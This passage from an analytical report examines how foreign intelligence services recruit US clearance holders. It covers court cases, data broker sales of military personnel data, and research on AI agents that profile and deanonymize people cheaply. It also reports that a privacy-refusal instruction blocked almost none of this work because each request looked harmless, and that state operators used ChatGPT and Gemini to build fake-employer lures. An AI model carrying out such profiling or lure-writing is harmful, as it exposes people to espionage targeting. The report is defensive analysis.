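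Wenheng Zhao, a construction electrician, had been in touch with Chinese intelligence since 2021. He sent blueprints for a radar system on Okinawa and plans for US exercises in the Pacific. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Liman and Beck put the Chinese government's combined payments to the two sailors at less than $30,000. They do not explain how Zhao's contact began or how investigators identified either man, and they do not mention debts for either.

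### David Slater and John Kurrle

Slater was a retired lieutenant colonel working as a civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces. In February 2022 he began receiving briefings on the war in Ukraine. Someone claiming to be a woman living in Ukraine, whom he knew only from a dating site, asked him what was on the screens in his special room and whether NATO had a secret plan to help. She called him her secret agent. According to Liman and Beck, prosecutors say he sent her classified information to impress her. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison in October 2025.

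Their account does not suggest that Slater was paid or identify who was writing to him. In a similar case, Colonel Kevin Luke, an Army veteran of 37 years, was sentenced to two years for sending a dating-site contact a photograph of a classified email about a future operation. For both men the reward seems to have been attention, which takes a recruiter only time to give, and neither would have appeared on a list of people in money trouble.

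*Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Kurrle, 62, who held a top secret clearance, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to helping North Korea place workers in remote jobs at Western companies under other people's identities. North Korea sends the workers' wages to its military and weapons programmes. Others used Kurrle's name and clearance in at least 88 job applications, many of them to government contractors. They received nine job offers between June and October 2025, with salaries from $120,000 to $190,000.

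About one application in ten succeeded, but the jobs brought in very little money. The longest lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Another company hired the impostor for a generative AI project for part of the US military and sent a laptop to Kurrle's house, where he received equipment for others to operate from abroad. The company then held a video call to verify the new employee's identity and noticed that the person did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It dismissed the impostor before any military work began, having paid almost $2,200 for 32 hours of onboarding.

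Kurrle must repay both sums, about $7,000 in total. Kapko does not report how Kurrle's accomplices found him, how much of the money he kept or whether he was in debt. Kurrle accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea but says he did not know of the connection at the time. He faces up to 20 years in prison. His accomplices needed his eligibility rather than anything he knew, which is another way to exploit a clearance holder.

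### The six cases compared

| Person | How contact began | Period | Money | How the case came to light | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbein Schultz, Army | Fake client on a freelance site | 2022–2024 | About $42,000 | Not stated | 84 months |
| Jian Zhao, Army | Former soldier, then brokers in China | 2021–2025 | $17,500 to forfeit | Not stated; office video recorded one sale | Due March 2027; up to 10 years |
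| Jinchao Wei, Navy | Stranger on social media | 2022–2023 | Under $30,000, shared with Wenheng Zhao | Not stated | 16.5 years |
| Wenheng Zhao, Navy | Not stated | 2021–2023 | Included in Wei's figure | Not stated | 27 months |
| David Slater, Air Force civilian | Dating site | 2022 | None reported | Not stated | 70 months |
| John Kurrle, contractor | Not stated | 2025 | About $7,000 to repay; his own share not stated | Video call exposed one impostor | Due January 2027; up to 20 years |

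Three of the six met their contact online. Jian Zhao was recruited through another soldier, and the published accounts are unclear about Wenheng Zhao and Kurrle. Recruitment that began online also drew on personal ties. Schultz's first contact was a stranger, but within months Schultz was trying to bring in a friend, and Duan supplied several people from his own circle. An intelligence service that gains one recruit online may therefore find the next through that recruit, without searching online.

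False identities seem to have mattered mainly at the beginning. Schultz suspected that his client was connected to the Chinese government, and Wei told a friend he suspected the same of his own contact. Both continued anyway, as Mallory had in 2017. Better disguises would help a recruiter get a first reply, but would probably matter less after that.

### Evidence of hardship

The published record shows no debts for any of the six, and Schultz's remark about the BMW is the only hint of them. By contrast, Jareh Dalke, a former National Security Agency employee, was clearly in heavy debt. The national security blog emptywheel noted that he seems to have taken his job at the agency, where he stayed 25 days, to steal documents and pay off what he owed. He looked for a buyer himself, so no recruiter picked him out for his debts.

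Six cases are too few to refute Herbig's finding that a third of American spies had trouble with debt. If that share held and the cases were independent, the chance that none of the six had such trouble would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent, which is unlikely but not remarkable. The cases are also not a random sample, and two do not fit the usual pattern of selling secrets.

The court record's silence about financial hardship is also weak evidence that the men were solvent. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant handed over protected information or took a bribe, but not why he wanted the money. "Personal profit" could mean either need or greed. Hardship more often comes out when defence lawyers ask for a shorter sentence, so the sentencing hearings for Jian Zhao and Kurrle in early 2027 may provide better evidence.

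The record does show service members willing to earn money on the side. Schultz was on a freelance website, Tian said he was looking for a job, and Jian Zhao was seeking buyers. A recruiter would not need a credit report to learn that someone wanted extra income.

### Payment against punishment

The payments were small relative to the sentences. Schultz received about $500 for each month of his sentence. Wei received less than $152 a month, even counting all the money paid to both sailors. If Jian Zhao receives the maximum sentence, the $17,500 he is forfeiting will come to about $146 a month. The size of the payments does not explain the length of the sentences. Wei's sentence is more than seven times as long as Wenheng Zhao's, and Slater was sentenced to almost six years with no reported payment.

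People don't have to be desperate to accept so little, because sellers don't expect to serve the sentence. Suppose Schultz had valued his career and seven years of freedom at $500,000. Taking $42,000 would then have looked worthwhile if he thought the chance of being caught was below about 8 percent. A solvent man who was overconfident could make that choice as easily as an indebted one. Wei's and Schultz's conversations show that they understood what they were doing, so they probably misjudged the risk of being caught more than the nature of the act.

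Schultz's 92 documents cost the buyers less than many people pay for a car. A foreign intelligence service could afford dozens of such sources if it had enough people to manage them. Managing Schultz took considerable staff time. Prosecutors list 80 separate acts in his indictment, and about half are exchanges between him and the client over what to collect, how good it was and what it was worth.

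### AI in the documents

Neither the Schultz indictment nor the Jian Zhao indictment mentions AI, and Kapko's account of the Kurrle case mentions it only as the subject of one of the jobs. This doesn't rule out its use, because prosecutors don't need to establish whether a person or a program drafted a message, and Schultz's client, who was beyond the reach of American courts, never had to hand over a computer.

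All the cases except Kurrle's began before the release of ChatGPT, so they are evidence about recruitment by people using ordinary messaging. They show that such recruiters could already do more remotely than in 2017, when Mallory travelled to China. The Schultz indictment describes no meeting, only an invitation to a Formula 1 race abroad and the promise of a "big signing bonus". The client found him, set his work, paid him and pushed him towards classified material, all online.

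Cases also take a long time to reach court. Agents arrested Wei about 18 months after his first contact, Schultz after nearly two years, and Jian Zhao more than three years after the start of the conspiracy he admitted. A recruiter who began using a language model in 2025 might not appear in an American indictment until 2027 or later, and the indictment might not mention the model. Companies and agencies that examine fake accounts while a campaign is running are better sources of evidence of AI use.

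## Finding vulnerable people: personal data, AI profiling and the laws that limit it

Court papers describe what recruits did after being contacted, but prosecutors seldom explain why the recruiter chose them. A recruiter looking for clearance holders in financial trouble needs information that is rarely in one place. Career pages often show where someone works but almost never mention debt, which appears in credit files that don't mention clearances. AI matters here if it makes these sources easier to combine, or if it can infer from a person's ordinary writing what neither contains.

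### Career pages, posts and stolen records

Foreign recruiters were already using LinkedIn pages and CVs in the 2010s. Clearance holders also write about pay, housing and family on social media and in forums, sometimes under their own names. In its November 2025 message, the Army assumed that recruiters were reading complaints about these subjects.

Other records reached foreign hands through theft. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations for the US government, disclosed that hackers had copied the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. In a related theft, the hackers took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

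The investigation records were unusually revealing because applicants had to fill in a long questionnaire and could face prosecution for lying on it. It asked about relatives, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health, bankruptcies, unpaid taxes, overdue debts and gambling losses. For a recruiter, their answers were close to a ready-made list of people with clearances and money problems.

The newest entries on the list, however, are more than a decade old. Someone who reported debts in 2014 may since have paid them or left government, and anyone who first applied later does not appear. Names, relatives and foreign ties change more slowly than bank balances, so the stolen files are probably more useful today for confirming that someone once sought a clearance than for finding who is in trouble now.

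The Chinese military also hacked Equifax, a credit reporting agency and data broker, in 2017, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The theft affected about 145 million Americans. The hackers took mostly names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which help link records about the same person but don't show who is behind on a loan.

### What data brokers sold to researchers

Data brokers, which collect personal data and sell it to third parties, offer more recent financial information. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) spent a year at Duke University testing how easily a stranger could buy such data. The US Military Academy funded the work.

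The researchers searched the websites of 533 brokers registered in Vermont or California and found the word "military" more than 7,000 times. They then approached 12 American brokers, using an American web address with a deliberately vague name, and bought data from three. They returned to those three with a .asia address and a website hosted in Singapore to see whether an apparently foreign customer would have more difficulty, and all three sold to them again.

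The table lists the eight files they bought, every one of which named individuals.

| Buyer's web address | People in the file | Price per person | What the file held besides names, postal addresses and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.20 | Branch or agency |
| US | 5,000 relatives and friends of military personnel | $0.20 | Nothing of note |
| US | 15,000 military personnel | $0.22 | Fifteen health conditions |
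| US | 5,000 active-duty personnel | $0.125 | Mobile numbers |
| US | 4,951 active-duty personnel | $0.21 | Income, net worth, credit rating, home value, politics, religion |
| .asia | 5,000 serving personnel and veterans | $0.32 | Mobile numbers |
| .asia | 5,000 serving personnel and veterans | $0.12 | Mobile numbers, home value, interest in gambling |
| .asia | 5,048 serving personnel and veterans | $0.25 | Net worth, credit rating, home value, children's ages, religion |

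Together the files cost $10,294 for 49,999 records, or about 21 cents per record. Larger orders would have cost less per record, and one broker quoted one cent per person for 1.5 million people or more. Financial details added little to the price, and a broker the team did not buy from quoted an extra 1.5 cents per person for a credit rating and one cent for net worth. The last file in the table also marked 359 of its 5,048 people as "money seekers", a marketing label that the study does not define.

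Brokers' checks on buyers varied widely. Five of the 12 brokers asked for nothing beyond payment details, and another two objected that they could not verify the customer's company. One of the five first asked to confirm the buyers' identity, then dropped the request when they changed how they paid. On the .asia order, the same broker wrote that it was "having a hard time internally" because it couldn't vet the company. It withheld income and credit data but sold the rest. Some brokers evidently saw the danger before any law required them to act on it. One location-data company refused to supply anything around military bases.

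The researchers disguised themselves less thoroughly than a foreign intelligence service would. They gave Duke's postal address on payment forms and disclosed their university affiliation on their Singapore website. They have no evidence that any broker looked at the site, but the American university's address may have reassured a broker. The test is therefore better evidence that brokers asked few questions than that they would knowingly sell to a hostile state.

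The quality of the data is also doubtful. In the file with the fullest financial information, 51 percent of the people were women and 72 percent were Republicans, but women make up about 17 percent of the US armed forces and surveys put Republicans at 34 percent. That gap suggests the broker drew on an unrepresentative part of the military or included many people who weren't in it. In another file, the number of children recorded for a household sometimes didn't match the list of their ages. The researchers did not test the credit ratings against real credit files, and no file recorded who held a clearance.

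Even a rough list is useful to a recruiter, who loses little by making mistakes. Sherman told The Record that information about personal debts could "theoretically" be used for blackmail. Whether any foreign service has bought such data is unknown. Sherman and colleagues, citing an analyst in Washington, report that brokers disclose little about who their customers are.

### Inferring income from ordinary writing

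Data brokers sell structured records, which a buyer can sort by credit rating in a spreadsheet without AI. Large language models add the ability to read what people write. A complaint about rent in one post and a mention of overtime in another mean little separately. An analyst who read all of a person's posts might connect the two, but few intelligence services could spare analysts to do that for thousands of junior staff.

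*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how well language models can infer personal traits from online comments. It used 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could tell about eight traits, such as age, occupation, location and income, and how sure they were. Nine language models then guessed the traits from the same comments. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, agreed with the researchers on 85.5 percent of the traits they were at least fairly certain about.

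GPT-4 was least accurate at guessing income. Its first guess matched the human label in 25 of 40 cases (62.5 percent), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 76 percent. Counting its second guess as well raised the figure to 87 percent. The model often chose "low income" where the human readers had chosen "no income", a mistake that would matter little to a recruiter.

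Human readers could judge income with reasonable confidence for only 40 profiles, about one in thirteen, although the researchers had drawn the comments from forums likely to contain personal details. Most people had not written enough about money. Income also differs from debt, since a well-paid officer can owe far more than a poorly paid clerk. The researchers checked the AI's guesses against the readers' judgments and did not ask the Reddit users what they earned.

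The larger change was in labour. The researchers needed about 112 hours to label the profiles, and they estimate that the models worked 240 times faster, which would take about half an hour, at a hundredth of the cost. Removing obvious clues gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could find, GPT-4 still used hints such as local slang to identify the right location about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

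GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models would presumably do better at the same task. But they cannot recover information that people never wrote down, and the lack of such information was the main limit on inferring income.

### Building a file on a named person

Staab and colleagues gave the models the text, but more recent systems search for it themselves. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as web search and take many steps unaided. They gave it only a person's name and employer or university. The agent searched the public web, kept what seemed to concern the right person and used each new fact to look for more.

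The first test covered 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and people checked every claim the agent reported. With the most accurate model tried, the agent reported about 96 claims per person in 21 minutes for less than $3. Of these, 93 percent were true, which left about seven false claims in each file, with no sign of which ones they were. Human investigators found 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct.

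Scientists are easy subjects because universities and conferences publish so much about them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent found 68 correct facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of what it reported about them. The researchers say half of the people they studied were scholars, and they treat the results as a likely upper bound.

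The agent estimated one volunteer's disposable income and wealth bracket from posts that were not sensitive individually. It found repeated visits to expensive restaurants in two cities and based its estimate on how often the volunteer ate there and what the meals cost. The volunteer confirmed that the estimate was right. No other result in these experiments comes as close to inferring a person's finances from public traces.

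The agent measured spending rather than debt, because people post meals and holidays much more readily than overdue bills. Heavy spending can come from wealth or from borrowing, so this is still some way from finding people in debt. Schultz, for example, wanted to get his other BMW back, but an agent that had seen only photographs of the cars might have judged him financially comfortable.

The low price changes who is worth looking at. At $3 each, AI-compiled files on all 5.4 million people in the US national security population would cost about $16 million. Human investigators, at the speed measured in the experiment, would need about 1.6 million hours, or 820 working years. A large state could afford either if determined enough, but only the AI files are cheap enough to compile without knowing whether they will be useful. The $16 million estimate assumes that an intelligence service has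 the names and that clearance holders leave as many traces as the volunteers did, though many are more careful.

AI companies could try to make their models refuse such work. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest version, a standing instruction to turn down tasks that invade privacy. It blocked almost nothing because each small request looked like ordinary summarising or sorting. The highest refusal rate was 7 percent, for one model at one stage of the process. Companies would be more likely to notice the pattern across a series of requests than in any single one.

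### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

People may be franker about debt when they write under a pseudonym, but a recruiter would still need to link the account to a particular clearance holder. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts.

The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they found 338 people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person based on what the person had posted. The agent searched the web for each person's name. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent, named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt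 cost between $1 and $4.

A further test started from a known career and searched for an unknown account, which would matter more to a recruiter. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. In their method, a model summarises each person's writing, a search tool picks out the most similar summaries, and a model compares the most likely candidates in detail. The system then scores its confidence in the match and gives no answer below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the people. An older statistical method, which compared lists of skills, employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

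These accounts were easier to identify than most, because someone who links a forum account to a CV isn't trying to hide and probably writes more freely about work than someone who is. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect their results to overstate how many truly anonymous people the method would find. For ethical reasons, they did not test it on truly anonymous accounts on Hacker News or Reddit, but they did test it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described past research, the agent seems to have identified nine, though nobody could confirm the matches for certain.

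There is also a base-rate problem, similar to the one that makes debt a poor test of loyalty. In the main tests every person had an account waiting to be found, whereas many clearance holders have no anonymous account at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of people who do have an account in the pool, T the share of those whom the system matches correctly, M the share of those whom it matches to the wrong account, and F the share of people without an account for whom it nevertheless names one. The proportion of its answers that are right is

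πT ÷ [πT + πM + (1 − π)F].

Suppose, for illustration, that a matching tool finds the correct account for half the people who have one (T) and a wrong account for one in twenty of them (M). It also returns an account for one in twenty people who have none (F). If everyone the recruiter searches for has an account, 91 percent of the matches are correct. If only one person in ten has one, 50 percent are correct, and half the admissions of debt that the recruiter attributes to targets were written by other people.

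An attacker can recover some of the lost accuracy by accepting only matches that are more certain, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account, their system could still identify about 9 percent of those who did, with 90 percent of its matches correct. A recruiter looking for a handful of sources doesn't need to identify a large share.

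People who write more online are much easier to identify. In a separate experiment, the researchers matched people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit with their comments in specialist film forums. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the system identified 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An anonymous account with years of remarks about a job, a town and a family is therefore much easier to trace to its owner than a single anonymous post about a loan, which is fairly safe.

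### What state groups did with Gemini

These experiments show what is possible, but evidence of actual use comes mainly from AI companies, which can see some of what their customers ask for. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described how government-linked hacking groups had used Gemini, Google's language model, in late 2025.

A North Korean group that Google calls UNC2970 often poses as corporate recruiters and focuses on the defence industry. It used Gemini to gather information on large defence and cybersecurity companies and to map specific technical jobs and their salaries. Google thinks the group was collecting material for convincing false identities and looking for "soft targets" it could use to break in. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on individuals, some of them in Pakistan,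 and on separatist organisations. Google did not see Temp.HEX act directly on this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

The link between research and attack was clearer for a third group, UNC6418, whose sponsor Google has not identified. It asked Gemini for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send deceptive emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

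Another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in May, adds that attackers asked AI models for detailed organisation charts of large companies, particularly their finance, internal security and human resources departments. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a prominent person's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

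UNC2970 probably researched salaries because anyone inventing a job offer has to know what the job pays. A salary range wouldn't show which employees needed money, since it applies to everyone in a post, whatever their finances. Neither of Google's accounts of this research mentions debt or financial distress. Both describe hackers looking for a way into computer systems, and an intelligence officer looking for a human source would ask different questions.

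Google can observe only its own products. An intelligence service could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where Google would see nothing, and a careful service would presumably do its most sensitive work there. The absence of debt from these reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried using AI to select indebted clearance holders, but it is still a reason to treat the danger as plausible and undocumented.

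### The American limits on selling personal data

When the Duke researchers bought their files, no general federal law prevented such a sale. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulated credit agencies, but not every company that held financial information. Senator Ron Wyden said in June 2022 that it was "perfectly legal" for a Chinese company to buy large databases of Americans' sensitive information from brokers. Two measures have since changed that.

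Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024, and it took effect that June. It bars data brokers from providing sensitive data about identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to organisations that those countries control. A company counts as controlled if people or firms based in one of the four own at least 20 percent of it. Sensitive data includes income level, bank balances and anything that reveals membership of the armed forces. The Act applies even to data about a single person. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

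However, the Act defines a broker narrowly, as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned, so an app that sells its own users' details is not covered.

The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since 8 April 2025, covers those sellers too. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries and prohibits Americans from knowingly selling sensitive personal data in bulk to any country on it. The thresholds, counted over twelve months, are 10,000 people for financial or health data, 1,000 devices for precise location, 1,000 people for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, 100 for human genomes, and 100,000 for linked identifiers such as Social Security and device numbers. Financial data includes debts, payment histories and anything from a credit report.

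The rule is stricter for data about government staff. It covers even a single record if the seller markets sensitive data as relating to current or recent federal employees or contractors, including the military. It also covers any amount of precise location data from listed sensitive government sites. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The two measures fill some of each other's gaps when applied to the Duke purchases. The file on 4,951 service members and their credit ratings falls below the Justice Department rule's 10,000-person threshold for financial data, but no threshold applies because the broker sold it as military. The rule doesn't cover a plain list of soldiers' names, addresses and emails, because it excludes contact details linked only to one another. The 2024 Act does, because the list reveals who is in the armed forces. Sending either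 file directly to a Chinese company would now be illegal.

Former staff have less protection. The department treats people as "recent" employees or contractors for two years after they leave, with an exception for senior officials. After that, the ordinary thresholds apply to a retired technician's credit record, although the 2024 Act still protects the technician's income data. What former staff know can stay valuable for more than two years.

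Until 8 July 2025, the Justice Department gave low priority to civil cases against companies that were trying in good faith to comply with the rule. Companies had until October 2025 to set up the required audits and customer checks.

### Routes around the rules

Resale is the most obvious weakness. Both measures deal mainly with buyers in the listed countries or owned from them, but the Duke team's fictional customer was in Singapore. Under the Justice Department's rule, an American broker may sell to a Singaporean company if the contract forbids the buyer to pass the data to a listed country, and the broker must report any breach it learns of or suspects. A front company for an intelligence service would readily sign that contract. The rule does make deliberate ignorance riskier for brokers, because it also covers what they reasonably should have known. How much this helps depends on whether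 brokers now ask the questions most of them did not ask in 2023.

Besides buying these files, a foreign state could steal them by hacking a broker or one of its customers, according to Sherman and colleagues. Restricting sales can't prevent such theft, or recover what hackers took from the Office of Personnel Management and Equifax. Sherman and colleagues therefore argue for a general privacy law that would require companies to get people's express consent before transferring their data. Fewer companies would then hold copies, leaving less to steal or resell. Such a law faces political as well as technical difficulties, because it would affect a multi-billion-dollar industry and every consumer in the country. The 2022 bill they cite did not pass.

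The restrictions do not cover public information. The Justice Department's rule exempts data lawfully available to everyone through government records or widely distributed media, and the 2024 Act regulates brokers' sales, so neither stops an intelligence officer abroad, or an AI agent, from reading a sergeant's posts. If the restrictions work, credit ratings will become harder to obtain and recruiters will rely more on what they can infer from public writing. Published experiments suggest that models are much better at working out who somebody is and where they live than at judging how much money they have.

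That leaves part of the defence to clearance holders and to the organisations that publish information about them. After their audits, several volunteers in Chen and colleagues' experiment stopped posting on the sites that had exposed them and separated accounts that had pointed to one another. The researchers also helped them send formal erasure requests, which removed some pages and later copies. Three quarters of the volunteers had found information that someone else had published without their consent. Employers, universities and clubs can reduce such exposure by leaving full names out of announcements that don't need them and removing hidden location data from photographs.

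## Fake employers and AI-made identities in documented campaigns

To seem credible on professional networking sites, recruiters usually approach targets through a fake persona, often backed by a fake employer with a name, a website and a job opening. AI can now make parts of both. Since 2019, journalists, researchers, AI companies and governments have described several campaigns in enough detail to separate what AI made from what people did by older means.

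### A generated face on LinkedIn, 2019

In the spring of 2019, a LinkedIn user named Katie Jones built up a small network in Washington. Satter (2019), in *Experts*, reported for the Associated Press that Jones did not exist and that a computer had probably generated her photograph. Her profile listed her as a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a prominent think tank, but the think tank had no employee of that name, and the University of Michigan could find no record of the degrees she listed.

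The specialists Satter consulted thought the portrait came from a generative adversarial network, which trains two programs against each other. One produces images and the other tries to tell them from real photographs, until the first can make a convincing picture of someone who does not exist. Hao Li, who ran a computer graphics lab at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on one cheek. The specialists based their view on looking at the picture, and nobody has confirmed it.

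A generated face has a clear advantage over a stolen one, which a suspicious person can trace to its owner by searching the web for the photograph. Jones's invented career gave her away instead. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London institute Chatham House, received an invitation from her and thought he ought to have heard of anyone who had worked in that post for years. He was already wary because a separate operation had recently targeted him.

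Few others checked. The profile had only 52 connections, but they included a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senator's senior aide and Paul Winfree, an economist then under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Winfree said he accepted every request. Satter spoke to about 40 other people who had connected with Jones, and many of them routinely accepted invitations from strangers. Other users could see each connection and take it as an endorsement, which made them more likely to accept too. A stolen photograph would probably have worked just as well as an AI-made one.

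Nobody has publicly identified who ran the account, which vanished shortly after the Associated Press asked LinkedIn about it. Experts thought its activity was typical of state espionage. Satter does not report Jones asking anyone for information, so the case is evidence only that an account with a probably AI-generated face gained entry to a useful network.

### Sham firms on a shared server, 2025

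Jones claimed to work at a real think tank, but other recruiters invent the employer as well. In January 2025, researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that works on national security, found a firm called RiverMerge Strategies while looking up geopolitical risk consultancies on LinkedIn. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, the firm claimed offices in Singapore and Colorado, then dropped the mention of Colorado in March. It sought people with government experience and talent recruiters with strong networks in Washington. Those recruiters could have brought in candidates who already trusted them.

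The researchers found that RiverMerge's website shared a server with four others from December 2024 to March 2025. One belonged to Smaio Intelligence, a real company in China. The others belonged to Dustrategy, Tsubasa Insight and Wavemax Innov, which, like RiverMerge, posed as consultancies or headhunters. FDD concluded that someone affiliated with Smaio had created all four sham firms. Smaio's own website went offline in mid-March, while a news outlet was reviewing the findings.

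The server belonged to Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Tencent rents servers to many customers, so this is weak evidence of who was behind the firms. The evidence in Cybersecurity Dive's report links the firms more strongly to one another than to any Chinese agency, although the site describes the operation as backed by the Chinese government.

Its account describes no use of AI. RiverMerge used the same method as Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, the Singaporean whose fake consultancy drew more than 400 CVs in 2018 and who was later sentenced to 14 months in prison. Even the CVs of people who go no further have some value. Max Lesser, an FDD analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that a government employee's CV could give China useful unclassified information about the inner workings of the US government.

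In 2025 the Naval Criminal Investigative Service described an equally manual effort. A foreign intelligence officer told an asset to create a company profile on LinkedIn, post a job advertisement and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves "open to work", according to Lybrand in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, a CNN report. Of the methods used in these campaigns, looking for that label comes closest to searching for people in money trouble. Recruiters can see it without a credit file or AI profile, though the people who use it may have lost pay or may just be bored.

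A sham firm can remain in use after it has been exposed. Late in 2025, someone claiming to work for a consultancy offered a former senior State Department official payment for an assessment of US policy priorities in Venezuela. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* reports that researchers had already published work that September linking the firm to a network of fake companies tied to China.

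### Emails for a Hong Kong consultancy

An AI company can sometimes see drafts of the website and advertisements that a sham firm later shows to outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

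In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", the operators asked for English emails written as if by employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators were on the mainland. One account also drafted an email from a supposed representative of a Shanghai public relations organisation.

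The emails invited state-level US officials, and policy analysts working in business and finance, to give paid advice. The operators wanted each message to cite the recipient's public service as the reason for the offer and to promise good pay but be vague about the work. The recipient was then supposed to join a video call. In one case, an operator uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American living in Shanghai and told ChatGPT to tailor the email to that person's background. Recruiters in the 2010s sent stock texts, but an officer with poor English can now use AI to write each target a different letter. Measuring how much this raises the chance of a reply would take experiments.

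The operators also used ChatGPT for research. They asked which states had the most federal agencies and officials, where the main federal offices were, which websites American finance professionals used to look for work, and what particular Voice of America presenters had covered in past interviews. ChatGPT answered from public sources. Each of these questions would look harmless alone, and Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty when they told models to refuse privacy-invading work.

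One account wanted help installing a face-swapping program, specifically its live mode, which replaces the user's face during a video call. The user claimed to be a novice, asked for simple instructions and uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications. ChatGPT supplied information from the program's public website and documentation. OpenAI does not report whether the user got the program working, but the request fits the plan, since the emails were meant to lead to a video call. A fake recruiter has an easier task on camera than the impostor in the Kurrle case, because the persona is invented and the target has no real person to compare it with. A colleague who looked plausible in the role could appear on camera without any software.

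OpenAI said the requests were not technically sophisticated and some resembled ordinary recruitment, but the fake company and the interest in geopolitics indicated a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment". It found no evidence that any target replied and could not determine whether the operators had sent the emails. It did not name an agency behind the accounts or describe any of the targets as clearance holders. Nimbus Hub also had a website with a staff page that matched several LinkedIn profiles, but OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT made the website or the profiles.

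### The Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026

Four months later, on 3 June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries published *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It was their first joint bulletin of its kind, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The bulletin attributes the fake-employer campaign to China's military intelligence services, whose officers or affiliates pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms outside China.

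According to The Record, the main change is that recruiters have moved from writing to targets on LinkedIn towards placing job advertisements, which it says number in the thousands. Applicants come to the recruiter, as they had come to Yeo, so they are less likely to wonder why a stranger got in touch.

The Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes what happens to people who apply. The recruiters rank their CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online, and the recruiter may ask about government contacts or, with military applicants, about their unit's activities, home base or ship. The candidate then writes a trial report on a subject such as China's bilateral relations or the defence of the Indo-Pacific. The recruiter explains that the client needs more privileged material for further reports. At some point the conversation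 moves to an encrypted messaging app.

Recruits receive between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report, and may earn more for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone they have never met. Korbein Schultz went through nearly the same sequence in 2022, so the method the agencies described was at least four years old, and recruiters had since spread it across more websites.

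The agencies do not say whether people or software rank the CVs. A language model could plausibly do it well, since the task is to read a career history and judge what the person might know. At five minutes each, a clerk could read the 400 CVs that Yeo collected in about 33 hours, so automation would save little time in an operation of that size but a lot in one that attracted tens of thousands of applicants.

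The ranking is based on access, and the bulletin doesn't mention money trouble. Recruiters may not need to look for it, because everyone on the list has already applied for extra income. Financial data has a larger role in a 2019 paper by the researcher Ming Shin Chen, described in The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026), a South China Morning Post story. The paper proposed that China combined hacked personnel files, clearance questionnaires, medical records and LinkedIn profiles in a single database to identify people who might be desperate, financially or otherwise. An intelligence service could use advertisements to attract applicants and a database to judge them, but neither the bulletin nor the published cases show a recruiter doing both.

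The bulletin also warns people with "indirect or peripheral access", such as academics, journalists and think-tank staff, because unclassified details can complete a larger picture. The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, some of whom faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances, but they give no numbers.

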